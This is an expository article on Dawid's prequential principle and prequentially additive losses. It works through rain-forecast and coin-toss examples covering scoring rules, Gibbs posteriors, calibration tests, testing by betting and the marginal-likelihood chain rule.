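# The prequential principle and prequentially additive losses in sequential prediction and belief updating

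## Forecasts, losses and belief updates: the terms

Sequential prediction means forecasting a series of outcomes one at a time, with each forecast made after the earlier outcomes and before the next one. The standard example is a person who states a probability of rain every morning and receives a penalty every evening that depends on that probability and on whether it rained. Statisticians use the running total of these penalties to judge forecasters and to revise beliefs, shifting credence away from hypotheses about the weather whose totals are large.

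The word "prequential" combines "predictive" and "sequential", as the statistician Philip Dawid explains in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*. His prequential principle is a rule for judging forecasts. Roughly, the judgment may depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes that followed. Much later, *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference* (Nicholls, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applied the word to belief updating, where it describes a way in which some losses add up over time. The two uses share a vocabulary, which causes a good deal of confusion.

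### Forecasts and scores

Each day's outcome x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it is dry. A one-step-ahead forecast is a probability p that it will rain the next day, issued when the outcomes of all earlier days are known. A forecasting system is a rule that gives such a forecast for every possible past. *Prequential probability* (Vovk, 2009) defines it as a function from finite strings of past outcomes to the interval from 0 to 1. One simple system adds 1 to the number of rainy days so far and divides by the total number of days so far plus 2. Its first forecast is 1/2, and if the first two days are rainy, its forecast for the third is 3/4.

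A forecasting system must supply a number for every possible past, but a forecaster uses only the numbers for the pasts that occur. Over ten days of rain or no rain, the system supplies 1,023 numbers and the forecaster issues ten of them. A forecaster may also have no system. In *Prequential probability*, Dawid and Vovk allow for a weather forecaster who simply produces a figure each day. Vovk points out that a real meteorologist also looks at temperatures and winds, which a function of past rain leaves out.

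A scoring rule S(p, x) turns a forecast and an outcome into a loss. Two rules are enough for most purposes:

- The Brier score is (p − x)². A forecast of 0.7 costs 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.
- The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast costs −ln 0.7 = 0.357 if it rains and −ln 0.3 = 1.204 if it stays dry.

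The Brier score for a single rain forecast is at most 1. The log score has no upper bound, and it is infinite if the forecaster declares rain certain and the day is dry.

Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster minimizes expected loss by stating the probability he or she believes. They are also strictly proper, because stating any other probability gives a larger expected loss. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability of rain is 0.7. Under the Brier score, stating 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and stating 0.9 raises it to 0.25. Some reasonable-looking losses are not proper. If the loss were the absolute distance between p and x, stating 0.7 would have an expected loss of 0.42 and stating 1 only 0.30, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast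 evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest, in 1950.

Under the log score, the expected price of a wrong statement has a name of its own. The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence of a distribution ν from a distribution π is

KL(ν‖π) = the expected value, under ν, of ln(ν/π).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ν‖π) is zero when ν and π are equal and positive otherwise. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, identify it with the extra expected log score that someone who believes ν incurs by stating π instead. If they believe an event has probability 0.7 but state 0.9, the excess is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.154.

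Propriety does not settle which of two imperfect forecasters is better. Suppose it rains on nine days out of ten, one forecaster says 0.7 every day and another says 0.99 every day. The Brier totals are 1.30 and 0.98, in favour of the bolder forecaster. The log totals are 4.41 and 4.70, in favour of the cautious one, because the log score punishes the single dry day so heavily. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such disagreements can persist even with unlimited data, and they conclude that the choice of rule has to fit the use to which people will put the forecasts. (They also warn that some authors reverse the sign and treat high scores as good. Here a score is always a loss, and low is good.)

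*Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) defines the prequential score as the sum of the daily losses S(p_i, x_i), where each forecast p_i may depend on everything observed before day i. A forecaster who gives rain probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4 before two rainy days and a dry one has a total Brier loss of 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.29.

### From prior to posterior

Belief updating starts from a set of hypotheses, and a parameter θ labels them. Let θ be the chance of rain on any day, the same every day and independent of the day before, and suppose for simplicity that it can only be 0.2 or 0.8. The prior π(θ) is the distribution over these values before the data arrive, say 1/2 on each. The likelihood p_θ(x) is the probability that the hypothesis θ gives to the data. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior:

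π(θ | x) = p_θ(x) π(θ) / m(x),

where m(x), the sum of p_θ(x) π(θ) over all values of θ, makes the result add up to 1. After one rainy day the likelihoods are 0.2 and 0.8, m(x) is 0.5, and the posterior puts 0.2 on the dry hypothesis and 0.8 on the wet one. The KL divergence of this posterior from the prior is 0.193, a measure of how far the rainy day has moved the beliefs.

Bayes' theorem needs a likelihood. The Gibbs posterior needs only a loss. If L(θ) is the total loss of θ on the data, the Gibbs posterior is

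ν(θ) ∝ π(θ) exp(−η L(θ)),

with the sign ∝ meaning "proportional to". The positive number η is the learning rate, and it sets how strongly the loss counts against the prior. When the loss is the log score and η = 1, the exponential is exactly the likelihood and the formula returns the ordinary posterior, 0.2 and 0.8. With η = 1/2 the same rainy day gives 1/3 and 2/3, a more timid revision. With η = 2 it gives 1/17 and 16/17.

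Martin and Syring (2022), in *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers*, explain that a Gibbs posterior needs a learning rate because it weighs the loss against a prior, which makes the scale of the loss matter. Multiplying the loss by ten leaves the best value of θ unchanged but can change the posterior a great deal. A probability model fixes the scale of the log score, but a loss chosen for other reasons has no given scale, so the learning rate has to set it.

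*A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013) shows that, for η = 1, the Gibbs posterior is the distribution ν that minimises the expected loss under ν plus KL(ν‖π), which penalises moving away from the prior π. The rainy day illustrates this with the log score. Keeping the prior gives an expected loss of 0.916 and a divergence of 0. Complete certainty in θ = 0.8 reduces the expected loss to 0.223 but raises the divergence to 0.693, so the total is again 0.916. The posterior has an expected loss of 0.500 and a divergence of 0.193, for a lower total of 0.693.

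A belief update is any rule that takes a prior and a loss on the data and returns a new distribution over θ. Terminology in this area is loose. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, observe that authors often use the language of belief for distributions that come from a loss the user chose, without a probability model.

### Two things that go by the name of "the loss"

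The rain forecaster pays S(p_i, x_i) on day i. This is a charge for a forecast, and the forecast changes from day to day as the forecaster learns. The L(θ) in the Gibbs posterior comes from a different account. It collects charges l(θ; x_i) against a fixed value of θ, which learns nothing and stays put for the whole series. Each evening brings one charge for the forecaster and one for every value of θ under consideration. With the Brier score, the three days from before look like this:

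| Who or what pays | Day 1: rain | Day 2: rain | Day 3: dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster saying 0.7, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| θ = 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.32 |
| θ = 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Estimation and forecast evaluation are easily confused because they often use the same formula. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the same scoring rule being used in estimation, where the analyst looks for the θ with the lowest average score, and in forecast evaluation, where the analyst compares the average scores of rival forecasters.

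The difference remains even when the forecast is computed from the distribution over θ. With weight 1/2 on each hypothesis, the average forecast is 0.5, and its log score if it rains is 0.693. The log scores of the two hypotheses are 1.609 and 0.223, which average 0.916. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on this difference. Bayes and Gibbs posteriors use the average score of single parameter values, whereas the paper's alternative uses the score of the averaged forecast. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2026) makes the same distinction for models in which the unknown is an entire function.

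A parameter's loss need not involve a forecast or any stated probability. Bissiri and colleagues use the example of a median, where the loss is the distance |θ − x|. If θ = 4 millimetres is a candidate for the median daily rainfall and 10 millimetres fall, the loss is 6 millimetres.

### Additive losses

Additivity is a property of the parameter's loss. A loss is additive if, for every division of the data into blocks,

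l(θ; all data) = Σ l(θ; block k),

where the sum runs over the blocks. Nicholls and colleagues state the condition for any partition, with the data taken in any order, so it is not enough for the sum to work when one cuts the series at a convenient date. The Brier loss of θ = 0.8 passes. Its total is 0.72, which is 0.08 for the two rainy days plus 0.64 for the dry one, and equally 0.68 for days 1 and 3 plus 0.04 for day 2.

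The squared distance between θ and the observed frequency of rain is not an additive loss. Over the three days the frequency is 2/3, so the loss for θ = 0.8 is about 0.018. If the days are split into blocks, the loss is 0.04 for the two rainy days, where the frequency is 1, and 0.64 for the dry day, where it is 0. These sum to 0.68, not 0.018. An average loss is not additive either, because block averages do not sum to the overall average. This is why Martin and Syring, who define the average loss, multiply it by the number of observations before putting it in the exponent.

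The forecaster's total loss is also a sum of daily terms, but only by definition, and it can depend on the order of the days. For example, suppose a system forecasts the probability of rain by adding 1 to the number of rainy days so far and dividing by the number of days so far plus 2. If the days are rain, rain, dry, it forecasts 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, for a total Brier loss of 0.924. If the dry day comes first, it forecasts 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, for a total of 0.944. The fixed value θ = 0.8 has a total loss of 0.72 in either order, and reordering the days never changes the total for a fixed value.

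A parameter's loss can also depend on past data. Let θ now be the chance that a day repeats the weather of the day before. With θ = 0.8, the log score for a dry day is 0.223 if the day before was dry and 1.609 if it was rainy, so the loss cannot be calculated from that day's weather alone. Some losses also depend on current beliefs, so the loss for the same θ and the same data varies with the distribution over parameter values at the time the data arrived.

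### Three questions

Three questions separate the schemes that go by these names.

1. **What does the assessment depend on?** It may use only the forecasts issued and the outcomes, or it may also need the forecasting system, including what the system would have said after a past that never happened.

2. **Does the total split into a sum, and what do the terms depend on?** Beyond the observation it is charged for, a term may depend on θ alone, on past data, or on current beliefs.

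3. **Does updating in stages match updating at once?** An analyst can take in Monday's data, treat the resulting distribution as the new prior, and then take in Tuesday's. Order-coherence is the property that this gives the same distribution as one update on both days together, whatever the blocks and their order.

For a Gibbs posterior with a fixed learning rate and an additive loss, the answer to the third question is yes, because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. McAlinn and Takanashi therefore say that this agreement holds by construction. Updating on two rainy days in turn moves the even prior to weights of 0.2 and 0.8, then to 1/17 and 16/17, and a single update on both days gives the same final weights. The frequency loss is not additive, and the results can differ. With η = 1, a single update on all three days puts a weight of 0.55 on θ = 0.8, while updating on the two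 rainy days and then on the dry one gives 0.50, the same as the prior.

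## A rain forecaster: what a judge may take into account

The prequential principle came out of Dawid's work on weather forecasters. By the late 1970s, meteorologists in the United States routinely gave probabilities of rain. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid asked what such forecasters should believe about their own records.

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which they give a probability of 30%, and likewise for every other probability. Dawid proved that forecasters must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run if their forecasts all come from one joint probability distribution over the whole future and they learn each outcome before issuing the next forecast. This is true however foolish the distribution is. Joseph Kadane, who commented on Dawid's paper, gave the example of a person who is sure of rain on every odd-numbered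 day and sure of no rain on every even-numbered day.

Two years later Dawid gave the name "prequential" to a general approach to statistics. As Dawid and Vovk describe it, the statistician turns a method of inference into a forecasting system and looks at how well its one-step-ahead forecasts do. Dawid, in *Prequential Analysis*, links the approach to a view of data as "just one darned thing after another". The rule for judging forecasts had several names. Vovk and Shen, in *Prequential Randomness*, note that Dawid called it "M2" in 1985, and that it later became the weak prequential principle. By 1999 Dawid and Vovk had two stronger versions to set beside it:

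- The weak prequential principle is that an assessment may depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes observed, not on the strategy behind the forecasts.
- The strong prequential principle concerns the probability statements that justify the assessment, such as "a correct forecaster fails this test 5% of the time". These must hold, at least approximately in long series, whatever joint distribution produced both the forecasts and the outcomes.
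- The super-strong principle extends this to forecasters who know more than past rainfall. The forecasts and the weather may both depend on the same extra information, such as temperature, and the forecaster may even randomise.

The strong principle matters because a judge who sees ten forecasts cannot work out the distribution they came from. Dawid and Vovk explain it with a story in which Nature colludes with the forecaster by reading the forecast every morning and making it rain with exactly that probability. The forecasts are then correct by construction, and a statement such as "5% fail" must be true of them whatever strategy the forecaster follows.

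### A judge who needs the strategy

Suppose it rains every day. Anna uses the forecasting rule from the previous section, (rainy days + 1)/(all days + 2), so she says 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Ben thinks the days are independent, and before the first day he wrote down the list 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … as his forecasts. Anna and Ben therefore have identical records of forecasts and outcomes.

Anna and Ben have different marginal probabilities. The marginal probability π_i is the probability a forecaster gives to rain on day i before any outcome is known. Ben's are the numbers on his list. Anna's are all 1/2, because her rule treats rain and dry weather alike until the data come in.

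A judge might average the differences x_i − π_i and require the average to approach zero. Anna's average stays at 1/2, while Ben's is 0.36 after three days and shrinks towards zero. The judge therefore fails Anna and passes Ben, although they said the same thing every morning. This is Dawid and Vovk's main example of a criterion that violates the weak principle.

It is a poor criterion for another reason too. Suppose Anna is exactly right, so that the chance of rain is drawn once at random between 0 and 1 and then applies independently every day. The frequency of rain will approach that chance, which is almost never 1/2, so the judge will fail Anna even though all her probabilities are correct.

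### Calibration

The repair is to compare the outcomes with the forecasts that Anna and Ben actually issued:

(1/n) Σ (x_i − p_i) → 0 as n grows.

This is the simplest calibration criterion, and both of them pass it on an unbroken run of rain. A law of large numbers for martingales justifies the criterion. A martingale is a running quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. If the forecasts come from the distribution that generates the weather, each error X_i − P_i has expected value zero given everything known the day before, so the running total of the errors is a martingale.

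In his short 1982 proof, Dawid divides the error on day i by i and adds up the results. An outcome that is 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the variance of this sum never exceeds (1/4)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41. The sum is a martingale with bounded variance, so it converges. Kronecker's lemma then implies that the plain average of the errors goes to zero. The proof does not assume that days are independent or alike, and it works for every distribution, as the strong principle requires.

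The same argument covers any selection of days, provided the judge decides whether to include each day before its outcome is known. A judge who chose afterwards could fail even a good forecaster by picking only rainy days. Selections matter because a poor forecaster can still get the overall average right. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, describes a forecaster who always says 0.5 while wet and dry days strictly alternate. The average forecast matches the overall frequency of rain, but a judge who looks only at days following a dry day finds that it rained on all of them.

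*Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) reproduces an example of Dawid's, 2,820 twelve-hour forecasts that one Chicago forecaster made between 1972 and 1976. The forecasts were well calibrated when grouped by stated probability, and checking this did not require knowing how the forecaster arrived at them.

Dawid and Vovk offer a test for a finite record. The judge chooses a large number B, waits until the sum of p_i(1 − p_i) exceeds it, and compares Σ(x_i − p_i)/√B with the standard normal distribution. With B = 25, a forecaster who always says 0.5 reaches the stopping point on day 101. If it has rained on 63 of those days, the errors sum to 12.5 and the statistic is 2.5, which a correct forecaster would exceed about 0.6% of the time. The judge needs the forecasts, the outcomes and a table of the normal distribution.

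### Example 6: the same forecasts, two significance levels

Some tests seem just as harmless but still depend on the strategy. In Example 6 of Dawid and Vovk's paper, outcomes can be any number, such as a temperature on some scale. N(m, v) stands for the normal distribution with mean m and variance v.

One forecaster uses an autoregressive model in which the first value is N(0, 4/3) and each later value X_i is N(0.5X_{i−1}, 1). The other believes the values are independent, with the first also N(0, 4/3) and the rest N(2, 1). Suppose every outcome is 4. Half of 4 is 2, so both forecasters give N(2, 1) from the second day on.

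Suppose the judge tests the last value, X_n, by its significance level, which is the probability under the model, before any data are seen, of a value at least that large. In the autoregressive model, each step keeps a quarter of the old variance and adds 1, so the variance stays at 4/3 and the mean at 0.

| | Autoregressive model | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts issued | N(0, 4/3), then N(2, 1) every day | N(0, 4/3), then N(2, 1) every day |
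| X_n as seen from the start | N(0, 4/3) | N(2, 1) |
| Distance of 4 from the mean | √12 = 3.46 standard deviations | 2 standard deviations |
| Significance level | 0.00027 | 0.023 |

The levels differ by a factor of about 85, although the forecasts and outcomes are the same. The observed value of X_n respects the weak principle, since it is just an outcome. Its level violates the strong principle, because to calculate it the judge must consider all the ways the series could have reached day n, including the forecasts that would have been made if earlier outcomes had been different.

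A test on the sum of the values does not have this problem in long series, even though the two models give the sum different distributions. After 100 days the sum is 400, and both models fail the test by nearly the same margin. The autoregressive model gives the sum a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 19.87, so 400 is 20.13 standard deviations too high. The independent model gives it a mean of 199 − 1 = 198 and a standard deviation of 10.02, so 400 is 20.17 standard deviations too high.

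The reason is that the sum of the values equals the total forecast error up to a scale factor and a constant, apart from the ends of the series. In the autoregressive model the errors are X_i − 0.5X_{i−1}. Each value enters their total once with weight 1 and once with weight −1/2, so apart from the ends the errors add up to half the sum of the values. In the independent model they add up to the sum minus a constant. Standardising removes the half and the constant, leaving the sum of the forecast errors, which are 4 on the first day and 2 on every other day in both models.

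A judge can also go wrong by using the issued forecasts in the wrong order. Vovk and Shen describe a forecaster who says 1/2 on the first day, then 2/3 after a rainy day and 1/3 after a dry one, and whose probabilities are correct. Each forecast after the first reveals the previous day's weather. Suppose the judge collects the whole list of forecasts, treats them as fixed probabilities for independent days, and calculates the probability that the weather would match the pattern encoded in the list. Over ten days this probability is at most 0.013, and it falls towards zero as the series gets longer, so the judge would always reject this forecaster despite the correct forecasts. To avoid this error, the judge has to commit to a test of each day's forecast before seeing that day's weather or any later forecast.

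### The game of Forecaster, Statistician and Nature

Dawid and Vovk build that order into a game. Each day Forecaster states a probability P_i of rain. Statistician, who plays the part of the judge, then buys H_i tickets at £P_i each, and every ticket pays £1 if it rains. Nature then chooses the weather. H_i can be a fraction, or negative if Statistician wants to sell. Statistician's capital changes by

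K_i = K_{i−1} + H_i (X_i − P_i).

Statistician starts with £1 and may never risk going into debt. If Forecaster says 0.3 and Statistician buys one ticket, the capital becomes £1.70 if it rains and £0.70 if it stays dry. The average of these, weighted by Forecaster's probabilities, is 0.3 × 1.70 + 0.7 × 0.70 = £1, so the bet is fair under those probabilities. Dawid and Vovk call a capital process with this property a farthingale. A farthingale is like a martingale, except that the expectation uses the probability just stated and does not require a distribution over the whole future.

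A convenient way to bet is to make a rival forecast. If Statistician thinks the probability of rain is q, Statistician can choose a number of tickets that multiplies the capital by q/p if it rains and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it does not. Every farthingale that starts at 1 and stays positive arises in this way. Suppose Forecaster says 0.3 every day, Statistician bets as if the probability were 0.5, and it rains on 50 days out of 100. The capital is multiplied by about 1.67 on each wet day and 0.71 on each dry day, so £1 grows to about £6,100 after 100 days.

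Such a gain counts against the forecasts because it would be very unlikely if they were right. When every bet is fair, Statistician's expected capital is £1 at whatever moment Statistician stops. If Statistician stops on reaching £c, c times the probability of getting there cannot exceed 1, so the probability is at most 1/c (Ville's inequality). This holds for every joint distribution, so the test satisfies the strong principle. Dawid and Vovk suggest measuring mismatch by 1 divided by the highest capital reached. In the example, this measure is at most 1/6,100.

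The game can also replace the probability theory used to justify calibration. If Statistician always buys tickets worth a fraction ε of the current capital, so that H_i = εK_{i−1}, with ε no larger than 1/2, the capital after n days is at least exp(ε Σ(x_i − p_i) − ε²n). If the average error is at least δ, choosing ε = δ/2 makes this at least exp(nδ²/4). An average error of 0.1 over 2,000 days therefore multiplies the capital by at least 148. By dividing the initial £1 among many values of ε, positive and negative, Statistician can make sure that either the forecasts are calibrated or the winnings have no limit. This doesn't require assuming that the weather has a probability distribution. Dawid and Vovk think this explains why many tests satisfy the strong principle, since each test is based on a betting strategy that works against any forecaster.

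### Testing by betting

The idea has since become a method of statistical testing. A basic principle of Shafer's *Improving Data Analysis by Testing by Betting* (2023) is that a bettor who starts with one unit of capital, and never risks more, discredits a forecaster to the extent that the final capital is large. Shafer calls the ratio of final to initial capital the betting score. On his account, the only question is whether the probabilities, objective or personal, are good forecasts relative to the bettor's knowledge and skill.

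Shafer's main concern is optional continuation, the practice of looking at some data and then deciding whether and how to collect more. He contrasts it with optional stopping, where the experimenter sets a stopping plan in advance. In an early example of the problem, Joseph Rhine's laboratory for extra-sensory perception stopped testing each subject once the success rate looked significant and then combined the scores, which invalidates ordinary significance levels. Betting scores remain valid under optional continuation. A team that turns £1 into £4 in one study can decide from that result to run another, stake the £4, and multiply it by 3 for a score of 12. If the second study goes badly, the team loses the £4 and its score is low.

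Ordinary theory would require a probability for the second study's result after every possible result of the first, and perhaps after every way the team's thinking might have changed in between. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) says Dawid "bravely argued" that the possibilities that did not occur should not matter.

*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) tests economic models by turning each inflation figure into a factor that multiplies a bettor's capital. For one-step-ahead forecasts, the product of these factors is guaranteed to be a legitimate capital process, and the usual stopping rule applies. For forecasts several periods ahead, the information behind successive forecasts overlaps, and the aggregated evidence no longer has that guarantee.

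In *Bet on Features* (2026), the forecaster states a quantile, such as a level that the outcome will stay below with probability 0.9. For this example, stakes must lie between −10 and 1.11 times the current capital so that the bettor cannot go into debt. The bettor may also use other features of each case, which makes the test more demanding because a forecaster can be right on average but wrong whenever some feature takes a certain value. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) applies betting to a model already in use. The bettor bets on p-values that are spread evenly between 0 and 1 while nothing has changed, and learns where to bet from a histogram of past p-values. A weakness is that after a change the p-values drift back towards an even spread, so a slow bettor has less and less to learn from.

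### Judging forecasts by the decisions they recommend

Statistician's bets measure whether forecasts are believable. People who use forecasts may care more about what happens when they act on them. Dawid and Vovk's prequential decision theory assigns each day a loss λ_i(x, a) that depends on the weather x and an act a. The recommended act is the one with the lowest expected loss if the forecast p_i is right. The judge adds up the losses of the recommended acts.

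Suppose carrying an umbrella means a loss of 1 in any weather, and being caught in the rain without one means a loss of 4. Someone who trusts the forecast should then carry an umbrella whenever it is above 0.25. If a forecaster says 0.3 every day and the true chance of rain is 0.2, following the forecasts means carrying the umbrella and losing 1 a day. Following a rival who says 0.2 means leaving it at home and losing 0.8 a day on average. After 1,000 days the forecaster is about 200 behind, and the gap keeps growing. Dawid and Vovk's criterion rejects forecasts when some rival with the same information can get ahead without limit in this way.

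A correct forecaster should not meet such a rival. Given what both of them know, the recommended act has the lowest expected loss, so the forecaster's loss minus the rival's has an expected value of zero or less each day. The rival can still get ahead by luck. But if daily losses are bounded, then with probability one the running total of these differences either settles to a limit or keeps falling to new lows without bound, so it cannot climb to infinity. This assumes the rival has the same information. Someone with a radar picture may well beat a forecaster who correctly gives the chance of rain based on yesterday's weather.

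The choice of loss limits what this kind of judge can detect. In the umbrella example, a forecaster who says 0.3 when the chance is 0.9 never incurs extra loss, because the same act is best at both probabilities.

The cumulative loss satisfies the weak prequential principle, because anyone can work out the recommended acts from the issued forecasts. The prequential score in the previous section is this cumulative loss when the act is to state a probability.

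But the principle does not require the judge to add up losses. Calibration averages errors, which can cancel out. The betting score uses a product, although its logarithm is the difference between two prequential log scores when the bettor makes rival forecasts. When forecasts are whole distributions, Dawid and Vovk also allow a judge to note where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution and apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which depends on the largest gap between two curves. And some sums of daily losses violate the weak principle. If the judge scores Anna's and Ben's marginal probabilities over three rainy days, the Brier losses add up to 0.75 for Anna and 0.42 for Ben, and these totals violate the principle just as the averages did.

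### Is it wasteful to ignore the strategy?

After nine days of rain, Anna and Ben still have identical records. If the tenth day is dry, Anna's rule gives a 0.83 probability of rain for the next day and Ben's list gives 0.92. An employer choosing between the two forecasters would surely want to know about the rule and the list, but under the weak principle the judge must ignore both.

A judge often has no strategy to examine. Kadane pointed out in 1982 that to write down a full distribution, a forecaster would have to anticipate every future observation and every new meteorological theory, and say in advance how each would change the forecast. Vovk and Shen add that it is unclear what a real forecaster's strategy is. To find out what the forecaster would have said after a different past, one would have to change the weather on some day, let the rest of the world respond, and see what the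 forecaster said next.

Vovk and Shen also offer a mathematical reply. They compare a bettor who sees only forecasts and outcomes with a critic who considers every forecasting system that could have issued those forecasts, and who rejects the record if the outcomes look untypical under all of them. For computable tests and infinite records, they prove that the bettor and the critic reject exactly the same records. Vovk later proved a related equivalence without the restriction to computable tests. The bettor therefore loses little by not knowing the strategy when judging whether the forecasts already made are bad. But the employer is asking about forecasts that have not been made yet, and so has good reason to look at Ben's sheet of paper.

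The weak principle is easier to criticise for permitting too much. Dawid and Vovk concede that even a criterion that passes every forecaster, or fails every forecaster, satisfies it. *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023), whose test is a ratio of two forecasting systems, likewise concedes that agreement with the principle is not enough to justify using the test. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) observes that even a well-calibrated forecaster may have no coherent joint distribution behind the forecasts.

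### The calibration dispute of 1985

Dawid was a Bayesian, although he told Vovk and Shafer (2023), in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid*, that his first reaction to the Bayesian approach as a student had been "what absolute rubbish". In 1982 he proved that coherent Bayesians must give probability zero to their own miscalibration, which happens to real forecasters all the time. If it rains on 80% of the days to which they give a 50% chance of rain, they cannot adjust later forecasts for that reason without becoming incoherent. Dawid said that this shook his confidence in the theory of coherence. The conflict would disappear if some distribution were sure to be calibrated whatever the weather did, which he thought doubtful but not impossible.

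Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no forecasting system is calibrated for every possible pattern of weather. Whatever the system, rain could follow a forecast of x with probability x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2, and 1 − x otherwise. After a forecast of 0.3 the chance of rain is then 0.8, and after a forecast of 0.7 it is 0.3. The chance never equals the forecast, so if the forecaster uses a figure infinitely often, the frequency of rain on those occasions will differ from it.

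In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Belot describes an even simpler version, which he credits to both Oakes and Dawid. It rains exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. On those days the outcome exceeds the forecast by more than 0.5, and on the other days it falls short by at least 0.5. In 1985, Mark Schervish showed that every forecasting system fails on uncountably many weather sequences, and that on some sequences every computable system fails. He concluded that sequences that cause such failures are as normal as those that don't.

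Dawid replied that they are still rare in one sense, because every computable Bayesian forecaster gives them a total probability of zero. Belot objected. He proved that for any forecasting system, the sequences on which it is calibrated form a meagre set, which is negligible in the topological sense. On this view, Bayesians are certain that they will be calibrated even though they know that failure is typical.

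Neither argument shows how often real weather behaves like this. Dawid measures rarity with the probabilities of the forecasters whose confidence is in doubt. But Belot's standard has odd results too, since it implies that a typical sequence of coin tosses has no limiting frequency of heads.

The prequential principle survives the dispute, because it is a rule for judges and does not promise that anyone can pass. Against the Nature that Belot describes, a bettor who backs rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5, and dry weather otherwise, soon becomes rich. That is the right verdict, since those were bad forecasts for that weather. A test that every forecaster was sure to pass would be worth little. (Belot notes that forecasters who randomise can win some variants of the game. To that extent a calibrated record is weaker evidence of knowing anything about the weather.)

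The dispute is a bigger problem for another of Dawid's ideas. In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, Dawid (1985) proved that two sequences of forecasts must come to agree if both are calibrated in a strict sense. The forecasts must come from a computable rule, and they must match the frequency of rain on every selection of days that a computer program could make in advance. Dawid proposed treating the agreed values as objective probabilities, relative to the information used. In 2004 he acknowledged that no such forecasts exist for some sequences of outcomes, and that no computable procedure can find them even when they exist.

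### Finite records

No finite run of days can contradict a claim about calibration in the limit, a practical defect that Kadane raised at once. Dawid admitted in 2004 that a definitive test typically needs infinitely many observations, and called this a potentially serious difficulty.

Even with an infinite record, a judge cannot fault some forecasts. Take a fair coin, and compare a forecaster who always says 0.5 with one who says 0.9 for the first toss, 0.7 for the second, and 0.5 + 0.4/i for toss i. The squared differences between their forecasts have a finite sum, so the two forecasters assign probability zero to the same events. A judge who rejects forecasts only when such an event occurs can therefore never reject one forecaster and keep the other. Dawid responds with what he calls Jeffreys's law, which holds that if data cannot eventually distinguish two theories, there is no need to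 distinguish them, because their predictions converge. By toss 1,000 the forecasts are 0.5 and 0.5004, so the choice between them hardly matters, but this convergence does not help someone who bet on the first toss at 0.9.

The normal test described earlier is approximate for finite records, and is accurate only when the record is long enough. The betting test is exact after any number of days, because Ville's inequality does not involve a limit, but it can give weaker evidence from the same record. For the forecaster who says 0.5 for 101 days, 63 of them rainy, the normal test gave a level of 0.006. A bettor who had decided beforehand to bet as if the probability of rain were 0.6 would have turned £1 into about £20, which supports a level of only 0.05. However, the bettor could have stopped on any day, or carried on past day 101, and the guarantee would still hold.

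## A Bayesian model scored by its successive predictions

Anna's rule for forecasting rain comes from a Bayesian model of coin tosses. The coin has an unknown chance θ of landing heads, the tosses are independent given θ, and the prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The model's probability of heads on the next toss is the posterior mean of θ, (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2).

Every Bayesian model whose prior integrates to 1 is a forecasting system, so a judge can add up the losses of its successive forecasts. Under the log score, the sum is the negative log marginal likelihood, which Bayesians use to compare models.

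### The chain rule

The marginal likelihood is the m(x) in Bayes' theorem, the probability that the model gave to all the data before any of them arrived. Write m_i for its value on the first i outcomes, with m_0 = 1. After i − 1 outcomes the posterior is

p_θ(x_1, …, x_{i−1}) π(θ) / m_{i−1}.

To forecast the next outcome, the model averages p_θ(x_i) over this posterior. Multiplying the likelihood of the first i − 1 outcomes by p_θ(x_i) gives the likelihood of the first i, and its average over the prior is m_i. The probability that the model gives to x_i is therefore m_i/m_{i−1}. In the product of these ratios every m except the last cancels, so

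−ln m_n = Σ −ln p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}).

The coin shows this at work. Write 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

| Tosses | Probabilities given to what happened | Product | Total log loss | Total Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 2/3, 1/4 | 1/12 | 2.485 | 0.924 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/12 | 2.485 | 0.944 |

The log loss on each toss depends on the model's current distribution over θ. Tails has a log loss of 1.386 if it comes third, after two heads, and 0.693 if it comes first. The total is the same in both cases because it equals −ln m_3, and m_3 is the average of θ²(1 − θ) over the prior, whatever the order of the tosses. The data are exchangeable under this model, meaning that every reordering has the same probability. Grouping the tosses doesn't change the total either. A single forecast for the first two tosses gives two heads a probability of 1/3, and multiplying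 this by the 1/4 for tails on the third toss again gives 1/12.

The Brier totals come from the three days of rain in the first section. The terms in a sum of squared errors don't cancel, so the total depends on the order of the outcomes.

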